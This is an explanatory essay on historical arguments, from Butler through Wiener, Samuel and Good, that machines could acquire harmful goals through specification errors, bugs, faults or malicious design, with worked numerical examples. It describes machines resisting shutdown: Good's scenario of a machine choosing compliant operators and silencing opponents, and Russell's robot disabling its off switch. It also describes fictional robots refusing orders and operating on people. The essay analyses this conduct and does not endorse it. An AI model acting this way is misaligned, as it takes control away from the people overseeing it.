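# Early arguments that advanced machines could acquire harmful goals through error or design

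## What it means for a machine to have a harmful goal

A machine has a harmful goal when it works towards a result that injures people. Essayists and novelists voiced the worry that machines could acquire such goals from 1863 onwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, lists the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who later raised it. Some writers blamed a careless instruction, others a programming error or a failing part, and others an enemy. Several of these causes can lead to the same disaster, so unless we distinguish them, it is hard to judge whether the early writers had in mind the danger that researchers study now.

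### Goals and subgoals

A system's goal, or objective, is the quantity or condition that its construction or training directs it to bring about. Having a goal in this sense does not imply having feelings or awareness. For example, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means to something else. For a program that plans treatment in a hospital, curing patients might be the final goal and booking an operating theatre a subgoal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If he is right, a capable system will tend to drop a mistaken subgoal by itself but keep a mistaken final goal.

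### How a harmful goal could arise

A specification error is a mistake in the stated objective, so the machine carries out its instructions correctly but produces a result its designers did not want. With a programming error, or bug, the objective is right but the code does something else. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same distinction for ordinary computer systems, which can fail their users either by departing from their specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

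Bugs and specification errors call for different checks. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, uses engineering terms for them. Verification compares a system with its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. Good verification will find a bug, but it will always miss a specification error, because the system does exactly what is specified.

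A random fault is a chance physical change in hardware, such as a flipped bit (a stored 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse) or a failing chip. It can occur without any human mistake. Avižienis and colleagues list production defects, gradual deterioration and radiation among the natural causes.

The remaining cases involve harm that someone intends. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a system for harm without changing its objective, whereas in malicious design, a person builds, trains or alters the system to have a harmful objective. Misuse requires no defect in the machine, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The distinction between misuse and malicious design is less clear when a machine takes orders in plain language. A user who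 tells an obedient system to poison a reservoir has given it a harmful task, but has not changed its standing objective, which is to do as users ask.

On a rival view, harm can arise without any of these causes, because a capable enough system with an ordinary goal would have reason to resist being switched off, among other things. One possible reply is that an objective that permits such conduct was badly specified to begin with.

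### A worked example: the medical planner

Suppose the hospital's planning program scores every treatment plan as cures minus 50 times deaths and picks the plan with the highest score. The weight of 50 means that one death counts against a plan as much as 50 cures count for it. Plan A cures 100 patients and kills nobody. Plan B cures 180 and kills 5. Plan C cures nobody and kills 40. The table gives each plan's score under the correct formula and several altered ones.

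| Change | Score in use | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | cures − 50 × deaths | 100 | −70 | −2,000 | A |
| Deaths left out | cures | 100 | 180 | 0 | B |
| Sign of the whole score reversed | 50 × deaths − cures | −100 | 70 | 2,000 | C |
| First binary digit of the weight flipped | cures − 18 × deaths | 100 | 90 | −720 | A |
| Sign bit of the weight flipped | cures + 50 × deaths | 100 | 430 | 2,000 | C |
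| Enemy rewrites the score | deaths | 0 | 5 | 40 | C |

Leaving out deaths is a specification error if the hospital asked only for cures. If the hospital's document mentioned deaths and a programmer forgot the term, the same line of code is a bug, and only the document shows which it is. The reversed score is more plausibly a bug, and an easy one to make, since some optimisation software maximises a value and some minimises it.

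A random fault could flip one bit of the weight. In binary, 50 is 110010 (32 + 16 + 2), and the computer stores one more bit for the sign. Flipping one of the six digits changes the weight to 18, 34, 58, 54, 48 or 51. Plan B produces 80 more cures than plan A but also 5 more deaths, so it scores higher only if the weight is below 16. The planner therefore still picks A after any of these six flips. Flipping the sign bit makes the weight −50, so each death adds 50 points and the planner picks C.

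So six of the seven possible flips leave the choice alone, and the seventh reverses it. Something similar holds in real computers, where, as Avižienis and colleagues note, many corrupted values never cause a failure: spare copies correct them, or the program overwrites them, or it never needs them. The planner's resistance does depend on the numbers, though. If the first two digits flip together the weight drops to 2 and plan B wins with 170. If the first and fifth flip, the weight is 16 and A and B tie. (The other 13 pairs still give A.)

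In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) imagined a more fragile system, in which a single stored bit makes the system friendly and a cosmic ray flips it. He thought this very unlikely but still worth guarding against. That seems about right for the planner too. A random change would rarely produce a harmful goal unless a designer had let a single bit decide between a good objective and its opposite.

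A bug, a flipped sign bit or an enemy could each lead a machine to choose plan C, so the choice is very weak evidence of its cause. Yampolskiy describes a similar case, in which a system for curing cancer tries to maximise cancer cases after somebody flips a sign in its scoring function. He classes this as a deliberate act that hackers might commit, but a programmer could make the same change by mistake. To find the cause, an investigator would have to check who edited the code and when, or whether the problem disappears after reloading a clean copy of the program into memory. Even a complete record may leave doubt about the state of mind of the person who typed the minus sign. Avižienis and colleagues observe that deciding whether a harmful mistake amounts to malpractice can take a board of inquiry or a court.

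The table has no row for deliberate misuse because misuse does not change the score. A poisoner could run the correct planner and carry out plan C, which it ranks last.

### Machines that merely fail

In the rows that end in B or C, the planner competently pursues a wrong objective. A machine with a good objective can also kill people if its information is incomplete. Suppose the hospital's records of side effects have gaps, so that plan B appears to cause no deaths. The correct score now gives B 180 points, the planner picks it, and 5 patients die, just as they do when the score leaves out deaths. If someone completes the records, the planner with the correct score goes back to A, but the planner that ignores deaths stays with B however good its information is.

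Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. An AI system that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. They class this as a mistake. Misalignment broadly means that a system pursues objectives in conflict with what its developers or users intend, but they reserve the word for cases where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They define knowing very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias left over from training, so the distinction between mistakes and misalignment is not sharp.

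Bengio and colleagues treat both kinds of trouble as malfunctions but discuss them separately. They list invented legal citations, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice as reliability problems. They also cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, a result that can be explained without assuming the models had a harmful goal.

Another way to tell the two apart is to take away the harmful option. If somebody deletes plan C, the planner with the reversed score picks B, the deadliest plan left, because 70 is higher than −100. A planner with a jammed display instead always shows whatever is third on the list. It might show plan C today, but after somebody reorders the list it will show A or B, regardless of who dies. A random fault could produce either machine, depending on whether it hits the sign bit or the display, so knowing how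 the trouble started isn't enough to tell whether the machine now has a harmful goal.

Researchers have tried to measure something close to this difference. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. If a planner picks C on every run, its error is entirely bias. A planner that picks A on most runs and B or C on the others, with no pattern, has a good deal of variance. The researchers then divided variance by total error to get a number between 0 (every error is consistent) and 1 (every error is inconsistent).

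Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams, software repairs and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than the smaller ones' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging many attempts at a question cut the variance in proportion to their number, but a system that acts in the world can rarely undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the result is more likely to look like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

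That conclusion warrants caution because the main models date from 2025 and the argument extrapolates from them to far more capable systems. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a goal. The planner with incomplete records errs in the same way on every run even though its objective is fine, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam may have learned something false. The most important limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective was close to what people wanted. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the gap between it and what people want would come to dominate the error as models improve. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the planner that leaves out deaths.

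Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because testing and other ordinary safety practices should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and because they expect severe harm to come more often from misuse or misalignment. This does not necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured what share of errors is inconsistent, since a small share of consistent errors could still account for most of the severe harm.

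### Written and learned objectives

The planner is a convenient example because somebody wrote its score in a file, where anyone with access can find the 50 and check its sign. Most current AI systems instead acquire their behaviour in training, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well, and no line of code contains the goal.

The marks given in training may reward something other than what people wanted, which is the familiar specification error. The system may also learn a tendency that differs from what the marks reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into these same two parts. The word "goal" may not always apply, however. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and much safety research in practice tests only whether they behave as intended.

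## Stories and essays about dangerous machines, 1863–1957

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published a warning that machines would one day rule the world, even without a mistake, fault or enemy. Over the next century Karel Čapek, Isaac Asimov and Jack Williamson imagined machines that become dangerous because of how people design, alter or use them.

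### Evolution and dependence

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* is a letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius". He argues that people are building the creature that will succeed them as the dominant one on earth. Machines have developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern far faster than any animal has changed. Butler argues that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for varieties of animals and plants. People keep and improve the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest, so machines become steadily more powerful and better at regulating themselves, although nobody sets out to create a rival.

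Butler describes an oddly mild future in which machines have no jealousy, greed or ambition. People will be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines will treat people kindly because they need them for food, repairs and the building of new machines. Butler even thinks people will probably be better off. Yet near the end of the letter he calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

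Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes an imaginary country that has abolished advanced machinery. It expands his earlier letter into a treatise, "The Book of the Machines", whose fictional author answers several objections. One is that machines exist only to serve, so any machine that stops serving will die out. He replies that the servant gradually becomes the master. He reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if all machines vanished, along with the knowledge of how to make them. He adds that people can't easily stop improving machines, because anyone who stops will fall behind rivals who carry on. Another objection is that machines cannot reproduce. He answers that red clover has a reproductive system even though it depends on the bumblebee to reproduce, and that people may play the bee's part for machines.

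People's dependence on machines could grow even if no machine wanted anything and every machine met its specification perfectly. The treatise describes the machines' "wrath" against people who neglect them, but the harm comes from competition with other people. It expresses fear of the speed at which machines are changing, not of any existing machine, and calls for destroying the most advanced ones while people still can. In the novel, its readers take this advice, and the resulting civil war reportedly halves the population. The side that wants to abolish machines fights with every known improvement in weaponry and invents several new weapons.

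Butler probably did not believe that machines would take over. In a letter to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872, about six weeks after the novel appeared, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the book to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by analogy with the natural world. In a preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, he also complained of the "specious misuse of analogy", without naming Joseph Butler's book.

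Butler had a motive for playing the theory down to Darwin, since some reviewers had taken the chapters as mockery of Darwin. He also published versions of the joke over nine years, in 1863, 1865 and 1872. Even so, his statement within weeks of publication is strong evidence that he did not mean it seriously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), an online timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, nevertheless presents the 1863 letter as a sincere worry and does not mention satire.

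Butler's evolutionary argument may be better than he thought. Turing took *Erewhon* seriously enough to cite it in 1951, and *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, identifies at least three writers from the period who discussed evolving, self-reproducing machines at length. Butler did identify a real weakness, though. Watches descend from clocks only because watchmakers learned from clockmakers, so it does not follow that machines will develop as animals did. His claim about dependence is stronger because it concerns how people behave around machines, and it would hold even if machines had nothing in common with animals.

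### A well-meant alteration

In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, the machines become hostile. The robots are artificial workers that a factory makes from a substitute for living matter, so they are closer to manufactured people than to engines. By the third act they have spread across the world, European governments have taught them to fight, and they have surrounded the factory. The managers trapped inside argue about who is to blame.

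Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, confesses that three years earlier he secretly changed how some of the robots were made, chiefly their "irritability", the physiological term for the capacity to respond to stimuli. He believes that this turned them from machines into beings who know they are stronger than people and hate them. He says that he did it for his own satisfaction and was bound to reckon with such a result. Helena, the wife of the general manager, Domin, says that she had asked Gall to give the robots souls, because she thought they "couldn't hate us if they were only a little more human". Domin tells her that nobody can hate man more than man, and Gall still insists that the experiment was his own.

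Helena's request resembles a specification error. She got the more humanlike robots she asked for, but the likeness had the opposite of the effect she expected. Although Gall altered the robots deliberately, the design was not malicious, because neither he nor Helena wanted them to hurt anyone.

Busman, who looks after the company's money, thinks the alteration hardly matters. Gall changed only a few hundred robots, about one in every million, which implies a total of several hundred million. Busman blames the total, and he holds customers responsible for it because demand controls output. Gall could still be to blame, because a few hundred robots could lead the rest. Radius, who commands the attack, has an exceptionally large brain that Gall gave him. The ordinary robots were not entirely reliable either. In the first act, a manager explains that they occasionally throw down whatever they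 are holding and grind their teeth, which he attributes to a mechanical breakdown.

These explanations are compatible. Gall may have given some robots a motive for revolt, but without weapons and numbers they would probably have lost. *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises the play as a story of robots that grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, and does not mention Gall's alteration.

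The epilogue adds a different kind of failure. A year after the massacre, the robots have dug up a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles day and night, and they have no room left for what they have made. Alquist, the one surviving human, asks them who it is for. Their makers wanted goods only to free people from work, but the robots have kept producing goods after killing the people.

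### Rules against harm

Čapek's robots have no rule against killing. Asimov, an American biochemist and writer, gave his robots three laws and then wrote stories about how things could still go wrong. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

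In "Runaround" (1942), the laws behave like forces of varying strength, even though their ranking always puts orders above self-protection. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. One of them gives the order casually, without mentioning that it is urgent. Speedy is an expensive model, so his makers have given him an unusually strong Third Law, which tells him to protect himself. A danger near the selenium pool could destroy him. He approaches until his drive to protect himself balances the order, then runs around the pool in circles.

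As an example with invented numbers, suppose the danger pushes Speedy back with a strength of 30 at the edge of the pool, and 1 less for every 10 metres away from it. The casual order pulls him in with a strength of 20, so the forces balance at 100 metres and he gets no closer. An urgent order with a strength of 40 would take him all the way to the pool. So would the casual order if his Third Law were half as strong, because the danger would then push back with a strength of at most 15.

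Speedy's rules work as his makers intended, and the trouble comes from combining a strong instinct for self-preservation with a weak order. He has not acquired a harmful goal, since he isn't trying to kill the engineers, but they will die if he keeps circling. One of them finally walks into the sunlight in front of him. Seeing a human in danger triggers the First Law, and Speedy rescues the engineer.

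In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robots' makers deliberately weaken the First Law, and as in *R.U.R.*, their reason is innocent. Researchers at a station in space have to work briefly near gamma rays, at doses that do them no serious harm. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation ruins the robots' brains. The station therefore orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, explains the danger with an example. Such a robot could release a heavy weight above somebody, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, so letting go would not count as causing harm. It could then decide not to catch the weight, because nothing would oblige it to act. When an angry researcher tells one of the altered robots to get lost, it takes him literally and hides among 62 ordinary robots that look identical.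 It eventually attacks Calvin.

Keeping the clause about inaction can be dangerous too. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", also from 1947, an inventor named Sledge, whose discovery led to a devastating war, builds robots he calls humanoids to prevent another. Their directive, as *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes it, is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm".

Almost any activity can hurt somebody, so the humanoids gradually take over driving, cooking and work with tools. Many people become miserable because they have little left to do. The humanoids count misery as harm and treat it with drugs or, if those fail, with brain surgery. They refuse orders to go away because leaving would end their protection of people. Sledge can't correct the directive because he designed the humanoids' central brain to resist human tampering, which had seemed a sensible precaution against people using the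 machines for war. He tries to destroy the brain and fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the story as an early illustration of how complicated human values are. A short rule about safety leaves out most of what people care about, including freedom and having something to do. That seems right, but the humanoids don't quite carry out their directive to the letter, because it also tells them to obey. When a person orders them to permit a risk, they cannot both obey and guard people from harm. Williamson has them put guarding first, as Asimov's laws do. Putting obedience first would have prevented this disaster, but then a humanoid would also have to commit murder if someone ordered it to.

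Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957) shows that a murderer can get help even from robots whose First Law forbids them to harm humans. On a planet where robots do nearly all the work, somebody uses them to poison a security official. One robot adds the poison to some water without knowing what it is, and another serves the drink without knowing that anything was added. The detective, Elijah Baley, concludes that the First Law forbids a robot only to do what it knows will harm a human being. Someone who understands the whole plan can therefore divide it into tasks that each look innocent.

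The robots in the novel have the objectives their makers intended, so the harm comes from deliberate misuse. Missing information misleads them, much as gaps in the records misled the hospital planner, but here someone created the gaps on purpose. Rewording the First Law would help little, since a robot cannot avoid a harm it cannot foresee. The culprit, an expert on robots, also has a larger plan to build warships with robot brains that would attack other ships without knowing that people were on board.

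### Likelihood and the good story

A story can show that a failure is conceivable, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Someone who thinks that ranked rules can never produce a deadlock has to explain what is wrong with Asimov's "Runaround". But the outcome of a story depends on the author's assumptions. Asimov makes the strong assumption that robots can reliably recognise a human being and judge what would harm one. Williamson makes his humanoids so powerful that no one can resist them.

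A story can't show that a failure is likely, because the author decides what happens. The details that make a plot convincing can also make it less probable, since each of them has to come true. If the plot of *R.U.R.* depended on five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. Robots could still be dangerous, because a disaster could come about in many other ways.

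Fiction may also distort people's judgement of which futures are likely. Bostrom (2002) calls this the good-story bias in *Existential Risks*. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will tend to overestimate the probability of futures that make good entertainment, because they feel familiar. He points out that few films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning and without being replaced. This would be less entertaining than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, but he thinks it may be much more probable.

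Bostrom recommends giving less credence to dramatic scenarios and more to boring ones. He thinks the total risk might go up as a result, so this is not necessarily a reason to worry less about machines in general. He puts the point conditionally, does not measure the bias, and describes the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. Readers can therefore learn from his argument which way to correct their estimates, but not by how much.

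On this reasoning, the robot army outside Čapek's factory should lose the most credibility. Asimov's robot stuck between two instructions should lose less, though he still had to add a daring rescue to make a story of it. Butler's gradual dependence has no villain or battle (he had to add a civil war when he put it in a novel), so readers may dismiss it too quickly. How likely it is depends on how readily people can still do without their machines, which can be found out by observation.

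## Wiener, Samuel and Good on the purposes given to machines, 1950–1970

In his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", so people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he bases this prediction only on how able the machines become. He doesn't mention mistaken instructions, faults or enemies there, or say what the machines would do once in control.

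Between 1950 and 1970, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked what purpose advanced machines would have. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written one of the first programs that learned from experience, thought Wiener's fears were groundless.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He set out his worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in Science, and again in the short book *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

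1. Machines can act faster than people can understand and correct them.
2. A machine pursues its stated purpose literally and ignores whatever its makers left out.
3. People are bad at foreseeing what the literal pursuit of a purpose will lead to.
4. So a machine with a sensible-looking purpose may do great harm before anyone can stop it.

Wiener's argument needs all three premises. If the machine were slow, people could correct it as it went along. If it worked out what its makers really wanted, their careless wording would matter less. If the makers had perfect foresight, they would not word the purpose carelessly. Wiener concludes that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

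Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but argues that they may do so long after it has finished the job. He compares this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. Having a brake or a switch isn't enough, because someone also has to know when to use it. Similarly, patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in.

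"Faster" here means faster than the people in charge find out what is going on, even if the machine itself is quite slow. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, he has about 1.8 million unsold bottles after six months. If he had checked the stock every week, he would have caught the problem at 70,000. A factory ten times as fast would need checks ten times as often to keep the loss the same.

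Nuclear weapons gave this premise some urgency. The historian Sungook Hong notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that a president had two or three hours to recall bombers before they reached the point of no return, but only a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles, which could not be recalled.

### The monkey's paw and the war game

Wiener says that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he illustrates this literal obedience with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father with a magic talisman wishes for £200. His son dies in an accident at the factory where he works, and the company sends £200 as consolation. The parents wish their son back, his ghost knocks at the door, and the third wish is for the ghost to go away.

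The monkey's paw story is a slightly awkward example, because there are many harmless ways to come by £200 and a literal talisman would have no reason to prefer the son's death. In Wiener's retelling, a holy man made the paw to show the folly of defying fate, which sounds more like malicious design than a specification error. His other example, Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, fits better. The boy orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't remember the words that stop it, although nobody wished him harm. A machine without malice could still choose something as bad as the paw did if the harmful route scored higher, as it did for the hospital planner that counted only cures.

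Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. The programmers would have to use a war game instead. A machine that plays to win on points may do so even if its own country is destroyed, unless the definition of victory includes the country's survival.

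Self-interest might lead people to leave survival out of the machine's goals. Wiener points out that if nuclear war is utterly self-destructive, generals, admirals and missile companies lose much of their purpose, so they have a motive to underestimate the damage. He offers little evidence that anyone was planning such a machine, saying only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea. His warning about war is therefore best read as an account of how such a machine could go wrong if they built it.

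Wiener also considers the reply that engineers can make machines fail safely. They can often arrange, for instance, for a failing pump to empty itself rather than explode. Wiener accepts this for dangers that people already understand, but a designer can't make a failure harmless without having foreseen it. The bottle factory, for example, might be well protected against fire and still bankrupt its owner.

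Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved. He would not ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over. He doubted that anyone could write down rules for what makes a translation good, so he suggested that an expert translator criticise a translation machine's work and teach it by exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine's purpose would then depend less on an exact definition, but human involvement would slow the machine down, and a rival in war or business might act first.

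### A program that beat its author

Wiener's best real evidence was Samuel's checkers (draughts) program. A simple game-playing program scores each legal move using fixed weights for factors such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces, then plays the move with the highest score. Samuel's program also used past games to adjust the weights in favour of positions that had tended to lead to wins.

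Wiener mentions 10, 3 and 2 as one possible set of weights for command, mobility and pieces, and 9, 4 and 4 as another. Suppose one move is worth 2 for command and 0 for mobility and pieces, while a second is worth 1 for command, 1 for mobility and 2 for pieces. With the first set, the moves score 20 and 17, so the program plays the first move. With the second set, they score 18 and 21, so it plays the second. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but the games determined their values, and he could not easily predict the moves.

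After 10 to 20 hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. Wiener took this to mean that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them. He later conceded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after a little more instruction. The program found new ways to win, which is good evidence that a program can surprise its author in its choice of means. But its final goal was still to win, so it is not an example of a program acquiring a new purpose.

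### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. In his view, a machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed, and any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel says that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

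Most of Samuel's passage could be true without damaging Wiener's argument, because none of Wiener's premises assumes that the machine has a will. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, bankrupts its owner by doing what he asked. Samuel's claim that a machine only carries out its instructions even supports Wiener's second premise, since such a machine will not supply a condition that its programmer forgot. In the passage, Samuel does not dispute Wiener's other two premises, that machines can act faster than people can correct them and that people foresee consequences badly.

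Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions describes subgoals. If a programmer tells a war machine to maximise points, and it calculates that sacrificing a city would gain points, then the sacrifice is a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's intention by the programmer's rules. That may settle who is responsible for the sacrifice, but it doesn't prevent it.

Samuel's strongest-sounding claim, that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in, is ambiguous. It could mean that everything a machine does follows from its program and its data, which is plausible, but people often fail to see what follows from their own instructions. It could also mean that the programmer foresaw everything the machine does, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample. Wiener observed in 1964 that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no difficulty in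 beating it.

Samuel has a better case against other things Wiener wrote. In the 1960 article, Wiener compares machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman owners, and says that the catastrophe Butler foresaw is coming nearer. A slave has wishes of his own, so a reader could easily conclude that machines would too. Newspapers encouraged that reading. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, they presented Wiener as a new, better-educated Samuel Butler. Samuel's reply is a reasonable answer to the idea that machines will develop a will and turn on us.

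But Wiener himself had said in 1952 that machines do not threaten us with an independent will, and that the danger is "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quotes this view in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers and adds that the conclusion is still valid. Wiener said something similar after their exchange, when an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand. He replied that there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

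Wiener and Samuel agreed that the fault would lie with people, but disagreed about how much harm it could do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. By 1981 he thought that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. This was a fair judgment of the computers of Samuel's day, which he said people used mainly to store and process information. But their good record is much weaker evidence about the machines Wiener had warned about, which could learn and had the power to act quickly and irreversibly.

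### Good and the intelligence explosion

Wiener thought that for a long time the brain would remain better than any machine at some level. Good considered what might happen once no such level remained. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM six months before Wiener's in Chicago, he argued that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

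Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) states the argument more carefully. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

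By Good's definition, the machine beats people at everything intellectual, so it will beat them at designing machines, which is the first step toward an explosion. An explosion also requires that improvements don't become too hard to find, and the definition doesn't settle whether they will. If each generation is 50% more capable than the last, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the original. But if the first improvement is 50% and each later one is half the size of the one before (25%, then 12.5% and so on), no successor reaches two and a half times the original's capability.

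An intelligence explosion would make the first machine's goal more consequential, though it would not in itself make that goal harmful. This is especially so if Bostrom is right that an intelligent agent has reason to preserve its final goals. Good recommends the aim of serving human beings, which is the kind of short phrase that worried Wiener. The humanoids in Williamson's story had this aim, and it led them to perform brain surgery on people.

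Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is demanding, because people would be relying on the machine's cooperation before they knew how to ensure it. A machine that wasn't docile could give them bad advice, and they might be unable to tell.

Wiener thought that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. If he was right, the condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. His evidence was again the Greek slave, but the comparison is weak here because the slave had interests before anyone bought him, whereas designers might be able to build a machine with no interests that compete with theirs. The comparison does show that a servant clever enough to be useful may also be clever enough to manage its master.

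Despite all this, Good wanted people to build the machine. His essay opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on doing so early. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the machine's implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1982 he returned to the question of what purpose to give it. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach might be to build the machine first and then ask it. But the machine would need some purpose while it worked on the answer, and Wiener's problem would apply to that purpose.

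### Switching off the power

Good also considered the suggestion that people could simply cut off the machine's power. In a 1970 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he describes how the machine might prevent this. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concludes that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

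The early steps in this plan are only advice, and fairly good advice. An employer might well want experienced, contented operators, so there may be no obvious moment at which someone ought to object. That makes the story more worrying than one in which the machine seizes the switch by force, although the plan works only if people keep following the machine's recommendations about who should control it.

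Good and Wiener both doubt that an off switch is enough, but for different reasons. Wiener's factory owner would stop the machine if he knew about the unsold bottles, so earlier information would solve his problem. Better information would do little in Good's case, because his operators might know all they need to and still leave the machine on. The machine has chosen people who are happy to keep it running.

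The passage doesn't explain why the machine would try to stay on. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Staying on is then a subgoal of an ordinary purpose. Russell quotes Wiener's warning in support, but leaves out Wiener's explanation that people can't interfere because the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene in time. The shortened quotation keeps Wiener's argument, but the reader gets Russell's reason for expecting people to fail instead of Wiener's.

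### Building machines for advantage

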